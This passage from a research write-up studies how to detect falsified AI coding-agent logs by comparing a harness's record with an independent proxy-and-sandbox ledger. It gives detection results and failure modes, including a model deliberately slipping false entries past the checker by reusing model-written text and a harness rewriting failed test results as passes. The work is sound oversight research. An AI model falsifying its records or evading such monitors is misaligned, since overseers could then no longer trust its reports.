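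The overstatement doesn't depend on the graders. Five people checked the program's labels on 100 citations and agreed with 82 of them. Before a new set of runs driven by GPT-5.5, the researchers also predicted that Claude would overstate its evidence by at least 10 points. It did so by 30. A model can therefore give the right answer but be wrong about how much of its evidence comes from anyone other than the agent.

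The next test used 115 pairs of records. One copy in each pair was genuine, and the other had a single omission, rewrite or invented entry. A reader saw one copy and had to decide whether somebody had altered it.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Genuine copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

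Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine records as altered. If one record in ten had been altered, only about 18% of Gemini's flags would be correct, compared with about half of Claude's. Claude was the most useful by this measure, but it missed half of the alterations.

The alterations were deliberately subtle, and clumsier ones would be easier to catch. The researchers fixed their editing script five times, until Claude could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when given both side by side.

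Readers had particular trouble with missing entries. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, too small a difference to be useful. It did suspect all 14 records with the invented test report. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude had quoted that report as the agent's own words every time.

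### Comparing two accounts

A second writer is a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same run. Dai and colleagues placed one at the two points that a harness can't avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and the sandbox (the closed environment where the agent worked) logged every process that started and every file that changed. The resulting record, which they call a ledger, has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.

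A program then compares the harness's record with the ledger:

1. It splits the record into units. A unit is one piece of the model's text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. Each log format needs its own rule for this, between 15 and 26 lines long.
2. It searches the record for every unit in the ledger. If one is missing, the harness left it out.
3. It searches the ledger for every unit in the record. If one is missing, the harness invented or changed it.
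4. It discards findings that match a short list of exemptions, which cover text that a harness may properly write without sending it to the model.
5. It reports whatever is left.

In an invented variation on Dana's review, the agent also deletes a file, and the harness hides this and changes the final report:

| Unit | In the ledger | In the record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to open five files | Yes | Yes | None |
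| Call to delete `fees_test.py` | Yes | No | Omitted |
| "I reviewed nine of the twelve files" | Yes | No | Omitted |
| "I reviewed all files" | No | Yes | Invented or changed |

Both searches are necessary because a search from the ledger to the record can't find an invented sentence, and a search from the record to the ledger can't find a deleted call.

The researchers tried the method under increasingly strict conditions. The last column counts genuine records that the third step flagged.

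| Test | Alterations reported | Genuine records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs driven by Claude, with rules developed on the same records | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Runs driven by DeepSeek, one unfamiliar record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs driven by GPT-5.5, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The GPT-5.5 test in the last row is the strongest evidence, because the researchers committed its rules and exemptions to their repository before the first run and didn't change them afterwards. In the DeepSeek test, they wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the program would have flagged 37 genuine records instead of one. In the GPT-5.5 test, the second step reported missing units in 15 of the 84 genuine records, but these were tool calls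 that SWE-agent had really dropped.

A program that never flagged anything would also score perfectly on genuine records, so the researchers compared 199 genuine records with the ledger from a different run. The program flagged all 199.

The GPT-5.5 test covered three coding agents. The researchers later added cline and opencode under the same rules. They reported that they detected 52 of 56 alterations and that the third step flagged none of the 56 genuine records. The count of 52 includes a correction made after the result. The original script couldn't read opencode's exported database properly and found only three of its eight omissions, which would make the total 47.

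### Where the comparison fails

A ledger's most basic limit is that it shows what the model wrote, not whether what it wrote was true. The false sentence in Dana's original log would appear in both accounts, so the program would not report it.

The ledger can also miss text that never passes between the harness and the model. A run often ends before the model sees the last tool output, so that output stays with the harness. One of the two misses in the GPT-5.5 test was such an output, which the researchers had changed from "FAILED" to "PASSED". The sandbox would have logged the process's exit code, a number that shows whether it finished successfully, but not the output's text. The program also doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes, since no other party has its own record of them.

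Dai and colleagues found another gap by giving a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asking it to slip one false entry past the program in each of 100 records. The program caught all 65 entries that used new text but passed all 35 that reused model-written text from elsewhere in the run, because it checked only whether the text existed in the ledger. A stricter version counted how often each text occurred. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 genuine cline records.

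The hardest case is a harness that falsifies what the model sees as well as the record. The researchers built a harness that changed a failed test result into a pass before either the model or the record received it. The proxy then copied the false result into the ledger, so the ledger matched the record. The sandbox's exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs. Without the sandbox, the ledger could have done harm. In the two runs where the code was still broken at the end, Claude correctly reported this from the record alone but changed its answer after it received the ledger. Two runs are too few to show how often this would happen.

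All of these tests ran in one team's sandbox, on programming tasks of seven minutes or less. Longer runs with subagents, remote services and interrupted sessions might produce more harmless differences between the accounts. Each new log format also needs its own rules.

### Who could keep the second account

Three parties are already in a position to keep one. Each sees a different part of the run.

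| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses | What a reviewer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and replies | What the tools really did | That the provider kept everything and isn't working with the harness's owner |
| Sandbox operator | Processes, file changes and, with a proxy, model traffic | Actions on outside services | That the operator didn't rewrite the ledger or leave a way around it |
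| Tool server | Calls to its own tools and the results it returned | Everything else, including whether the result reached the model unchanged | That the server logs honestly |

The model provider's records are a useful check on the ledger because the user's organisation can't edit them. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their GPT-5.5 test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For cline and opencode, which receive replies in a continuous stream, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316 calls, respectively. If a provider keeps no data, there are no copies to retrieve. And when one company supplies both the model and the harness, as OpenAI does with Codex, the two sets of records aren't independent.

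A sandbox operator sees more but also has to be trusted more. In the GPT-5.5 test, the only way out of the sandbox was through the proxy, and the harness had no permission to write to the ledger. No run made an outside connection. These measures protect the ledger from the harness but not from the operator, who owns the database. Regular anchoring, in which a digest of the ledger is sent to an outside party, would stop the operator from rewriting old entries unnoticed, but the operator could still leave something out before sending the next digest.

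The tool server, the third candidate, provides the best evidence of actions in the outside world. For example, a bank's records can confirm the payments in an agent's log and show any that are missing from it. Matching the two sets of records would require a shared identifier like the one Kühlewind and Birkholz propose.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest another approach for future work, in which the component that relays tool calls would run on protected hardware. This hardware can prove to outsiders which program it is running, so a reviewer could check that the program matched a published version instead of relying on the operator's word. The reviewer would still have to trust the hardware's keys and make sure that the agent had no other route to its tools.

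A second account also creates a second copy of everything sensitive in the first. The proxy receives every prompt and tool output, including any passwords that the agent prints. The storage needed is modest. In the GPT-5.5 test, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times the size of the records. It took up 2.78 times their size as the researchers stored it, because two of the agents rewrite their whole log at every step.

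Dana's team could get much of the benefit without a blockchain by running the proxy on a server that the agent's developers can't administer and sending the latest digest to a timestamping authority every hour. Anyone who wanted to hide a tool call would then have to alter both the harness's log and the proxy's ledger before the next digest went out.
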